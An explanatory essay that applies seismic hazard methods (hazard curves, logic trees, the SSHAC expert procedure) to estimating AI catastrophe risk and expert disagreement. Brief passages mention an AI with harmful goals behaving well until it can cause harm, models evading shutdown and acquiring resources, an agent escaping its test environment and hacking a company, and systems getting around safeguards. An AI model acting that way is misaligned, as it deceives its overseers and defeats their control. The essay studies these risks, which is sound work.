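In the first case, the chance of a catastrophe can never exceed 10 percent, however long the system runs. Years without a catastrophe are also evidence that the system is safe. If it is dangerous, the chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is e^(−1), or 37 percent. Under the analyst's initial beliefs, the system is dangerous in 10 of every 100 possible worlds. About 3.7 of those 10 would have no catastrophe in 20 years, and neither would the 90 safe ones. The credence that the system is dangerous therefore falls to 3.7/93.7, or 3.9 percent. If the rate were known, 20 years without a catastrophe would be good luck and would not change the forecast.

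The single figure of 0.5 percent a year doesn't show any of this, or what would help. If the rate is known, the only way to lower the risk is to make the system safer or use it less. But if the analyst doesn't know whether the system is dangerous, research could settle this before anyone switches it on.

An AI researcher describes making this mistake in *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty*. The researcher had argued that if running an imaginary system called SketchyBot for one month had a 5 percent chance of destroying the world, running it for five years would have about a 95 percent chance. That is correct if each month carries an independent 5 percent risk. If the 5 percent is instead the probability that SketchyBot is the kind of system that destroys the world on its first day, the risk is 5 percent however long it runs.

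One commenter on the post noted that the risk compounds because the months are independent. Another, who works on keeping software running, said that most of the danger in practice comes when someone first turns a system on. The researcher still gave a lot of weight to the possibility that an AI system that starts out safe has a roughly constant risk of becoming dangerous while it runs.

A quiet period is weaker evidence that AI is safe than it appears from the arithmetic. A system with harmful goals might behave well until it had a good opportunity to cause harm, in which case its early good behaviour would be little evidence of safety. If the analyst's dangerous system could not cause any harm in its first 20 years, the analyst's credence would still be 10 percent after those years.

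New models bring back some of the uncertainty that experience with old ones removed. Suppose each of five generations has a 5 percent chance of being catastrophically unsafe. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one generation is unsafe is about 23 percent. If all five depend on the same training method, and the only question is whether that method works, the chance is still 5 percent. Actual AI development is probably somewhere between these cases, and the more the generations have in common, the less the risk grows with each new one.

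Seismologists typically handle this kind of ignorance with alternative models, as Cal OES's *Beyond Button Pushing* (2020) explains. Keeping those models separate would preserve the difference between the table's two columns. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) goes further and recommends tools for expressing uncertainty about AI without probabilities, because there is so little evidence for estimating them.

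### From the curve to a design level

Building codes set a requirement by choosing a rate and reading the corresponding level of shaking from the hazard curve. At the invented site with two earthquake sources, shaking exceeded 0.2 g at a rate of 0.002 a year and 0.4 g at 0.00035 a year. Based on interpolation between these points, a code that allows a 10 percent chance of stronger shaking in 50 years would require buildings to withstand about 0.2 g, and one that allows a 2 percent chance would require about 0.38 g. Cornell's method leaves the choice between those chances to the people who weigh safety against cost.

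Engineers fix the rate and look up the severity on the curve, because they can strengthen a building but cannot make earthquakes rarer. AI regulators would probably do the reverse. They could fix a severity, such as 1 million deaths, and require developers to keep the rate of anything worse below a limit. Other industries already have limits of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and British nuclear power, and *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) adds the American nuclear limits.

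| Field | Outcome | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US buildings | Collapse in an earthquake | 1% in 50 years, or about 1 in 5,000 a year |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | "Unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
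| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |

Each of these limits applies to a single building, plant or hour of flight, so the total risk grows with the number of buildings, plants or hours. If 400 reactors each just met the American limit for core damage, core damage would occur at one of them about every 25 years. A limit for each AI company or model would have the same weakness, and the number of models in use can grow much faster than the number of reactors.

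### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards. One risk threshold might be that AI must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds better in principle, but too hard to evaluate reliably for companies to depend on. They recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

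This resembles how building codes work. Builders follow rules that the code's writers chose with the chance of collapse in mind, without calculating that chance themselves. Engineers can connect those rules to the risk through a hazard curve and a fragility curve, but AI companies have no agreed way to show that a model just below a capability threshold poses an acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a numerical limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

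Most companies have capability thresholds but no risk thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they do not usually state how likely or severe a harm they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company 7 percent on setting a risk tolerance because its framework only implies one. The reviewers ask the company to state the maximum risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

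In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to translate the companies' thresholds into a common unit. For cyber attacks, they use the expected harm that AI adds per year, compared with a baseline of roughly $500 billion a year from all cybercrime. Most of their other inputs are illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological attacks. Like SaferAI's expected losses, this unit does not distinguish many small frauds from a rare disaster with the same average yearly harm.

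For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm. An auditor would measure AI progress, establish its past trend and check whether a new model departs from it. Crossing the threshold would be a good reason to redo any risk estimate that assumed the old pace, though the threshold does not itself measure risk.

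Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies usually set the risk limits in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, and that companies must then show they comply, whereas AI companies mostly govern themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would have the board of a single project to build highly capable AI set the limits, and suggests that the board might tolerate less risk of an irreversible loss of control than of some other harms. Instead of numerical limits, some campaigners want "red lines" that rule out the worst outcomes entirely, whereas building codes allow some risk of collapse. Jackson and colleagues trace these red lines partly to arms control and to the ethics of absolute prohibitions.

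Any numerical limit for AI would also need to state the period it covers. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 1 percent a month, a company that stayed at the cap for ten years would have a 70 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if each month's risk were independent. A regulator could instead limit the total risk for the whole period and count the risk of each decision against that total. Each estimate could also expire after a year, or sooner if the company releases a much more capable model.

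## How do seismologists use logic trees to handle disagreement?

Seismologists often disagree about which faults are active, how large their earthquakes can get and which ground-motion model suits a region. A logic tree lets analysts calculate the hazard under every combination of answers instead of choosing one set. The OpenQuake documentation traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Kulkarni and colleagues and describes logic trees as an essential part of PSHA today.

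### Nodes, branches and paths

A logic tree has a node for each question that the analysts can't settle. The branches leaving a node are the alternative answers, and each has a weight for the analysts' confidence in it. The weights at a node add up to one. A path takes one branch at every node, which gives a complete model and therefore a hazard curve. The weight of a path is the product of the weights of its branches.

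The tree below is invented. Its first node has two source models, A (weight 0.6) and B (0.4), and its second has two ground-motion models, 1 (0.7) and 2 (0.3). All the rates are for shaking above the same level.

| Path | Weight | Annual rate of exceedance | Weight × rate | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then 1 | 0.42 | 0.0001 | 0.000042 | 5% |
| A, then 2 | 0.18 | 0.0004 | 0.000072 | 8% |
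| B, then 1 | 0.28 | 0.001 | 0.00028 | 32% |
| B, then 2 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.00048 | 55% |

The mean hazard is the sum of the fourth column, about 0.00087 a year, or a return period of about 1,140 years. The median is the second-lowest rate, 0.0004 a year, or a return period of 2,500 years, because the path with the lowest rate has 42 percent of the weight and the two lowest together have 60 percent.

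Aleatory variability, such as the scatter in shaking, is already inside each path's curve. The spread between the curves shows the epistemic uncertainty.

The tree also shows that the disagreement about sources affects the rate more than the disagreement about ground motion. Averaged over the two ground-motion models, the rate is 0.00019 a year with source model A and ten times that, 0.0019, with source model B. Averaged over the source models, the rate with ground-motion model 2 is only four times the rate with model 1. Someone with money for one research project should probably spend it on studying the sources.

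Real trees are much larger. UCERF3, a 2015 forecast of California's earthquakes, combines two maps of the state's faults, four models of how fast those faults slip and 180 sets of assumptions about the sizes and rates of earthquakes. That makes 1,440 paths, or 5,760 with the four models that convert long-term rates into probabilities. The paths give similar chances, from 97 to 100 percent, of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in California within 30 years. For magnitude 8 or more, the chances range from 0 to 32 percent, with an average of 7 percent.

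When a tree has too many paths to calculate, analysts can sample them at random in proportion to their weights. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), a guide mainly for studies of nuclear sites, advises sampling at least 200 paths to estimate the 5th and 95th fractiles.

### Mean against median

In the invented tree, the mean is more than twice the median, and 55 percent of the mean comes from a path with 12 percent of the weight. If the rate on that path were 0.04 a year instead of 0.004, the mean would rise almost sixfold, to 0.0052, and the median would stay at 0.0004. The mean would then be higher than the rate on every other path, and those paths together have 88 percent of the weight.

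This sensitivity can be a reason to use the mean. If the weights are probabilities, the mean is the expected number of exceedances a year, and a 12 percent chance that the hazard is very high should affect how strong a building needs to be. The median ignores how bad the worst paths are. But the mean can also depend mostly on a branch that hardly anyone believes in. Budnitz and colleagues accept that formal decision theory uses such an average, but they consider it incomplete to give a decision-maker only the average when epistemic uncertainty is large, because unlikely high values can then dominate it.

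### The Livermore and EPRI studies

The choice between mean and median became a practical problem in the late 1980s, when two large studies estimated the hazard at nuclear power plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 sites for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) studied 56 of them, with funding from a group of nuclear utilities. At most sites, the two studies' mean hazard curves differed significantly, but their median curves were much closer.

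Livermore asked 11 experts to map the earthquake sources and estimate their activity, and five to provide ground-motion models. The experts worked individually and had little contact with one another. EPRI grouped its earth scientists into six teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted three ground-motion models.

One of Livermore's ground-motion experts had an unusually large effect on the results. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) compares the results with and without this person, whom it calls attenuation expert 5, and notes that the expert's original input mattered most at rock sites. The department left expert 5 out of the interim estimate for its own facilities. Including the expert would have raised the peak acceleration by about 25 to 40 percent. Expert 5 later switched to a different model.

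Expert 5 was only part of the explanation. The U.S. Department of Energy found that the two studies were very similar and shared some experts, but differed mainly in how they assessed uncertainty. Livermore also used more ground-motion models, which reflected a wider range of opinion. The department advised against using either study's mean curve directly, though it considered the medians stable.

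Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* reports that their new answers reduced the mean rate of shaking above 0.2 g by a factor of 5 to 30. The new estimates of earthquake activity alone reduced it by a factor of about five. The new ground-motion estimates, which included expert 5's change of model, made no difference at some sites and reduced the mean tenfold at others.

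The experts on earthquake activity had hardly changed their preferred values. The main problem was how Livermore had asked about their uncertainty. In the 1980s it sent them questionnaires asking for a and b in the Gutenberg–Richter law and a range for each. But the two constants are linked, because a line with a higher a needs a higher b to fit the recorded earthquakes.

Suppose an expert's best estimates are a = 4 and b = 1, as in the earlier hypothetical region, which has an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more about once in 10 years. The pairs a = 4.5, b = 1.1 and a = 3.5, b = 0.9 fit that rate equally well, and they imply 0.0006 and 0.0016 earthquakes a year of magnitude 7 or more. A computer that draws a and b independently will sometimes combine a = 4.5 with b = 0.9. That pair implies 0.016 earthquakes a year of magnitude 7 or more, which is 16 times the best estimate. It also implies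 ten times as many earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more as the region actually has.

In the second round, Livermore interviewed the experts and asked how many earthquakes they expected at each of two magnitudes. It also showed them curves based on recorded earthquakes and on their own earlier answers. Their uncertainty shrank at every magnitude. This suggests that much of the original mean probably came from combinations of numbers that no expert would have defended.

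Even after these revisions, the mean and median rates were far apart for the strongest shaking. At the Arkansas plant, Sobel's mean rate is 2.4 times the median for shaking above about 0.05 g and about ten times the median above about 1 g.

### The SSHAC procedure

Nobody could fully explain why the two studies differed, so the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993. Robert Budnitz chaired it, Cornell was one of its seven members, and it produced the 1997 guide. The committee concluded that studies disagreed mainly because of how analysts had collected and combined expert judgements, and most of its advice is about those two steps. It did not try to decide which study was right.

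The committee wanted experts to know which role they were playing. A proponent argues for a particular model, as scientists normally do. An evaluator considers all the models, including any of their own, and decides how much weight to give each. The same person can play both roles at different stages of a study. A third role is the resource expert, such as a geologist who has mapped the faults near a site.

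The guide describes four levels of study. At the first three, an integrator (one person or a team) chooses the weights and takes responsibility for them.

| Level | How the study arrives at its weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | The integrator reviews published work |
| 2 | The integrator also questions proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | The integrator brings these people together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators judges the models, and a facilitator organises the panel and combines its judgements |

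A study can use different levels for different questions. A minor, uncontroversial question may need only a literature review, while a disputed one whose answer strongly affects the hazard estimate may justify a panel. The most important studies can cost a million dollars or more.

At every level, the aim is to represent the centre, body and range of the views informed specialists would hold if they had all examined the same evidence. On a Level 4 panel, evaluators first give their own judgements and then estimate the views of this wider community. They do not have to agree on the science, but the committee hoped they would agree on how to represent the disagreement, which it thought was much easier.

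Its trial workshops gave some support for this. Experts chose different ground-motion models when they could pick only one, but assigned very similar weights when they could use several. Some disagreements turned out to be misunderstandings, and one participant said, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees." This shows that discussion can bring experts closer together, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

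The committee expected that experts' judgements could usually be given equal weight after enough discussion. But it allowed the facilitator to give an outlier less weight if equal weights would misrepresent the wider community. This rule could have limited the effect of Livermore's expert 5, but it would also limit that of an outlier who was right.

Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) reviewed a decade of these studies in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* and identified interaction among experts as the essential part of the process. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since revised the guidance twice. The current version, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), has much more advice on Level 3, because the original guide concentrated on Level 4. The 2018 version also describes the aim as capturing the range of "technically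 defensible interpretations", so an integrator has to judge which models the evidence can support and no longer has to guess what an imaginary community would think.

Switzerland was an early test of Level 4. The operators of its nuclear plants commissioned a study called PEGASOS, which finished in 2004 and put the hazard at the four plant sites well above earlier estimates. Jens-Uwe Klügel, an engineer at the Gösgen plant, argued in 2005 that the method had exaggerated the uncertainty and that the results did not fit Switzerland's earthquake history. Several PSHA specialists, including members of the SSHAC committee, published replies defending the method. The operators then paid for a refinement project, which lasted until 2013 and used newer ground-motion models and better data on the ground beneath the plants.

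Klügel's employer had an interest in a lower estimate, but the complaint was plausible because Livermore had found that its own first study exaggerated uncertainty.

### Are the weights probabilities?

Calculating a mean from a logic tree treats the weights as probabilities. This is strictly correct only if the branches at each node are mutually exclusive (no two can both be right) and collectively exhaustive (one of them must be right). Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that real trees can meet these requirements. Two ground-motion models fitted to many of the same recordings are hardly exclusive alternatives, and neither is exactly right.

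The meaning of a logic tree's results depends on whether its weights are probabilities or only ratings of the models' merits. If they are only ratings, the invented tree's mean of 0.00087 is an average of four opinions, not an expected number of exceedances a year. If the weights are probabilities and one path is right, there is an 85 percent chance that the true rate is no higher than the 85th fractile. Otherwise, an engineer knows only that paths with at least 85 percent of the weight give rates no higher than that.

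Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the requirements are an obstacle only for people who think a branch represents a model as "true". An analyst could instead treat a weight as the probability that a model is the best one in the tree. Barring ties, only one model can be the best, so the weights can be probabilities even if every model is wrong.

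This justifies making the weights add up to one, but it limits what we can conclude about the earth from the tree. The best of four models could still be badly wrong, and the weights would not show it. Budnitz and colleagues mention that, under certain assumptions, weights can instead reflect how accurately each model forecasts. That would connect the weights to evidence, but there is very little evidence about the strongest shaking.

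According to OpenQuake, the current debate over branches and weights began in 2005. Seismologists also disagree about which result to report. Some prefer the mean because a decision usually needs a single probability. Others prefer fractiles because they let a regulator choose openly how cautious to be, for example, by using the 85th fractile instead of the median.

*Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (Taroni, Marzocchi and Selva, 2014) argues that logic trees have conceptual and practical drawbacks, and compares them with an ensemble model. An ensemble treats the available models as a sample of the answers that scientists could defend, and fits a continuous distribution to them. For the invented tree, it would allow the true rate to be 0.0006 or even 0.006 a year, although no path gives either value. Analysts still have to decide how much weight to give each model and what shape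 the distribution should have.

Experts may find it hard to choose weights consistently. Runge and Scherbaum (2012) address this problem in *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA* and note that even selecting models is often a major challenge in regions with few earthquakes. An expert may be able to say which of two models is better without knowing whether it deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.8. In the invented tree, changing source model B's weight from 0.4 to 0.2 would cut the mean from 0.00087 to 0.00053.

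### Branches that overlap, share assumptions or omit the truth

Overlapping branches can change the result without any new evidence. Suppose the analysts had given the invented tree's two ground-motion models equal weight, producing a mean of 0.00115 a year. Another team then publishes a slightly altered version of model 2 that gives almost the same rates, and the analysts add it as a third branch with equal weight. The mean rises by 20 percent, to 0.00138, because what is essentially one model now has two-thirds of the weight. Analysts can avoid this by making the two versions share one model's weight, but it is harder to decide how much to reduce the weights of models that overlap only partly.

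A more serious problem is an assumption that every branch shares. California's previous forecast, UCERF2, assumed that a rupture could not spread from one fault to another. It predicted nearly twice as many earthquakes between magnitude 6.5 and 7 as California had, and seismologists suspected this assumption was the cause. UCERF3 allowed ruptures to spread between faults.

This produced a large change for the Calaveras Fault, east of San Francisco Bay. UCERF2 put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more on this fault within 30 years at 8 percent, with a range from 2 to 22 percent. UCERF3's average was 25 percent, above the top of that range. No change to the weights in UCERF2 could have produced an average that high. UCERF3 may be wrong too, but its result shows that a tree's range can be misleading when all its paths share a doubtful assumption.

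The 2023 US national model, NSHM23, has branches that range from faults divided into strict segments to faults with no segments (Milner and Field, 2023, *Hazard implications and epistemic uncertainties of the updated fault-system inversion model*). Other branches vary b on individual faults from 0, where large earthquakes are as common as small ones, to 1, the usual Gutenberg–Richter value. Milner and Field (2024), in *A comprehensive fault system inversion approach*, say that this range covers the viable models more completely than UCERF3 did. They also found that most of the changes in hazard from UCERF3 to NSHM23 came from new inputs, especially the models of where faults are and how they move.

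A large logic tree can still leave things out. The long-term version of UCERF3 rests on 15 key assumptions, and the version that accounts for the time since each fault last broke leaves out the tendency of earthquakes to cluster. All 5,760 paths of that second version omit clustering, so comparing their results can't reveal how much clustering would change the estimate.

### Two probabilities for the Nankai Trough

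On September 26, 2025, Japan's Earthquake Research Committee published two estimates of the probability that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 to 9 would strike along the Nankai Trough, off the country's Pacific coast, within 30 years. It estimated "60 to 90 percent or higher" using one model and 20 to 50 percent using another, and declined to combine the two. The government estimates that such an earthquake could kill up to 298,000 people.

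*Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), explains where the numbers came from. The committee's earlier forecast, which had reached about 80 percent, assumed that the time until the next earthquake depends on the size of the last one. The committee measured size by how far the ground rose at Murotsu, a port in Kochi Prefecture, in the earthquakes of 1707, 1854 and 1946. Critics objected that it had ignored errors in these measurements and used this method only for the Nankai Trough.

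The new higher range comes from a version of that model that allows for the errors. The lower range comes from the model the committee uses for other earthquakes, which needs only the dates of past earthquakes, not the uplift at the port. The committee said it could not determine which model was scientifically better.

A logic tree would have required weights for the two models. With equal weights and the midpoints of the ranges, 75 and 35 percent, the mean would be 55 percent, which lies in neither range. That number would be reasonable for pricing insurance, but it would hide the disagreement between the models. JST also advises against combining the forecasts into a single range of 20 to 90 percent or higher.

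However, the committee said it was preferable to emphasise the higher of the two forecasts, on the principle of acting when in doubt. This is the kind of safety advice that Cornell wanted to keep separate from the hazard estimate, but the committee did publish both numbers and give its reason. The choice does not affect the official danger rank, because the committee puts both forecasts in the highest of three ranks, which covers any probability of 26 percent or more.

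Local officials were unhappy with the result. Tokyo Weekender reports that Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, called the discrepancy "extremely confusing" and asked the national government to explain it more clearly. Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname, worried that the wider range of figures would make people care less about preparing for disasters. A representative of Wakayama Prefecture also feared confusion. One from Kochi Prefecture said that officials there would probably focus on the higher probability. In a logic tree, that would mean giving the other model almost no weight.

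## Would a logic tree help when AI experts disagree?

A logic tree could help with any part of the disagreement that experts can state as a separate question, such as whether training tends to give AI systems dangerous goals. It would help less if experts differ on all the questions at once because they start from different views of how the world works. There is evidence of both kinds of disagreement.

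### What divides the experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to work out why, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics who, in the institute's 2022 tournament, had given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The other eleven participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The institute found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

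For eight weeks the participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their forecasts hardly moved. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and three of the six people who lowered their forecasts gave the political response to AI as their reason. Such projects have also had mixed results in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change and most of the rest called it complicated.

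Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers would change someone's forecast, and tested the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. In a typical pair of opponents, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and the concerned participant put it at 22.9 percent. Learning the answer would shrink that gap by only about 5 percent on average. The concerned participant would move to 30.5 percent on a yes and 19.4 percent on a no, while the sceptic would stay at about 0.2 percent either way.

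Many sceptics said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour more seriously than theory. Since then, an OpenAI agent has escaped its test environment and hacked another company, so it would be worth asking the same people again.

The two groups agreed on more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both thought there was about a 90 percent chance that by then AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant way, how often it would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

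The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Concerned participants tended to think that survival would require many things to go right, an argument Soares had made against Carlsmith's six steps. They pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others.

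The September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree* reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, pair optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and find where they conflict. They separated root conflicts from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another conflict. On average, 40 percent of the root conflicts were about causes and 26 percent about forecasts, compared with 19 percent about current facts and 11 percent about values. One podcast is a narrow sample, and guests may not state their real reasons. Still, a logic tree can represent disagreements about causes and forecasts, although its weights cannot settle a conflict of values.

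Distinguishing root conflicts from derived ones would also keep a tree small. Yann LeCun, an optimistic AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimistic one, had seven conflicts, but four of them followed from a fifth, which was whether AI will become more capable gradually. Analysts could represent all five with a single node.

### A draft tree for AI

A draft tree could start with four questions: how fast AI progresses, whether dangerous goals arise, whether safeguards hold and how society responds. Each question mixes ignorance, chance and human choice, which belong in different parts of the calculation.

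| Question | Ignorance: put on a branch | Chance: put inside each path | Choice: calculate separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does AI progress? | Whether AI research keeps speeding itself up | When a particular breakthrough comes | How much companies invest, and whether governments slow them down |
| Do dangerous goals arise? | Whether present training methods tend to produce them | Whether one training run produces them when a similar run does not | Whether a developer releases a system that shows warning signs |
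| Do safeguards hold? | How well they work against systems more capable than their overseers | Which of many attempts gets through | How much developers spend on them |
| How does society respond? | How well institutions could contain a fast disaster | Whether a smaller disaster comes first | Whether governments act after it |

Choices need separate calculations because the people making them will read the results. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An insurer could use that forecast as a weight, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to restrict a release. The government needs separate estimates of the risk with and without the restriction.

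In a logic tree, a branch for fast progress has no agreed effect on the risk until the tree also specifies whether safeguards work. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. Ten thought the risk would be higher, eight lower, and four the same. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI.

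In the closest existing work, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked AI experts to build simplified Bayesian networks of forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their probability of extinction from AI by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Unlike a logic tree, which branches on which model is right, these trees branch on events that people will eventually observe. The same events could help analysts revise a logic tree's weights.

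The small tree below uses invented numbers. It gives the annual rate of AI catastrophes that kill more than 1 million people, under current policy and under a policy of slower releases. Dangerous goals are common on branches with a total weight of 0.3 and rare on the others. The assumption that safeguards fail against highly capable systems has a weight of 0.4, and the assumption that they hold has a weight of 0.6.

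| Path | Weight | Rate under current policy | Rate with slower releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals common, safeguards fail | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Goals common, safeguards hold | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Goals rare, safeguards fail | 0.28 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| Goals rare, safeguards hold | 0.42 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Mean | | 0.0028 | 0.0008 |

The top path accounts for 87 percent of the mean under current policy. Slower releases reduce the mean by about 70 percent and don't raise the rate on any path, so people with very different weights could agree that slower releases reduce the risk. They might still disagree about whether the reduction justifies slowing releases. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this kind of agreement can matter more for decisions than accurate totals, because two models may produce very different yearly losses but the same ranking of safety measures.

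The example treats the two nodes as independent, which is probably wrong because a system with dangerous goals might try to get around its safeguards. If the weight on safeguards failing were 0.7 when dangerous goals are common, the mean under current policy would rise from 0.0028 to 0.0045. Analysts would have to ask experts for weights that depend on the earlier branches. The 2023 study did not collect such weights, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists correlations between cruxes as a subject for further research.

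### Two ways to average forecasts

A logic tree's mean is an arithmetic average, but forecasters often prefer a geometric average, which for two equally weighted numbers is the square root of their product. They usually apply it to odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) rather than to probabilities, although the choice makes little difference when the probabilities are small.

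The table shows how the two averages behave, using the 2022 tournament's median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, which were 3 percent for experts and 0.38 percent for superforecasters. The extra experts are invented, and each has a weight of 5 percent.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| The two medians, equally weighted | 1.69% | 1.07% |
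| With an extra expert at 50% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| With an extra expert at one in a billion | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The expert who forecast 50 percent accounts for three-fifths of the 4.1 percent arithmetic average. The expert who forecast one in a billion barely changes that average but halves the geometric one. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study gave that forecast. A single forecast of zero would reduce the geometric average to zero.

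The choice can matter far more than this. In a rough 2023 exercise, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for base rates in classes of events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. One class was the emergence of a species much more intelligent than the others. Estimates of the share of resources that such a species takes over ranged from less than one ten-billionth to 50 percent. Their arithmetic average was 5.99 percent, about 400 times their geometric average of 0.0141 percent. For the share of other species that it drives to extinction, the arithmetic average was 6.69 percent, about 13 times the geometric average of 0.524 percent.

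The factor of 400 is an extreme case, and it concerns shares of resources, not probabilities of a catastrophe. Some other rows in the exercise must contain an error or use different inputs, because their geometric average is higher than their arithmetic average, which is impossible with the same numbers and weights. The exercise is more useful for showing how much the results depend on the analyst's decisions. The probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how Freitas-Groff interpreted and combined the classes.

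If the weights are probabilities, the arithmetic average is the overall probability of the event. Analysts can also add the arithmetic averages for separate pathways to get the average total. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction through misuse a 1 percent chance and extinction through loss of control a 9 percent chance, while another gives the reverse. Both think the total is 10 percent. The arithmetic average is 5 percent for each pathway, which adds up to 10 percent. The geometric average is about 3 percent for each, which adds up to 6 percent.

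The geometric average of odds gives the same result whether analysts apply new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose a discovery multiplies everyone's odds of extinction by ten. The tournament medians become 23.6 and 3.7 percent, with an arithmetic average of 13.6 percent. If analysts instead average the original medians first and then apply the evidence, they get 14.7 percent. The geometric average is 9.8 percent in either order. Supporters of the arithmetic average can reply that the evidence should also shift some weight to the group that considered the discovery more likely, which makes their result 14.7 percent in either order.

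A hazard curve adds up pathways, so the arithmetic average suits it better. The geometric average may be a better summary of a panel whose members are all making noisy guesses at the same number. Rosenberg and colleagues used the geometric average to combine two opponents' probabilities for a crux. With either average, readers need to see the separate forecasts, since a small change in who is on the panel can move the average a lot.

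### Who could run a SSHAC process for AI?

An AI version of the SSHAC procedure would need evaluators whom both camps trust. Employees of AI companies know the systems best, but their employers benefit from low estimates. Many safety researchers chose their field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have less at stake, but some in the 2023 study said the technical questions were far outside their expertise.

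Sceptics already have little trust in AI alignment researchers' estimates of risk. The institute asked participants how they would react if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of existential risk. This was one of the most informative questions for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said they would not change their forecasts.

The 2023 participants did part of an evaluator's job when they summarised their opponents' arguments, but nobody asked them to assign weights that their opponents would accept as fair. Asking them to do this would be a cheap experiment, and a better test of whether the procedure could work for AI than another attempt to make the two groups agree.

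The evaluators would also need shared data. A seismic panel can start with a common catalogue of earthquakes and recordings of shaking. But much of the best evidence about AI belongs to the companies, including what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate them.

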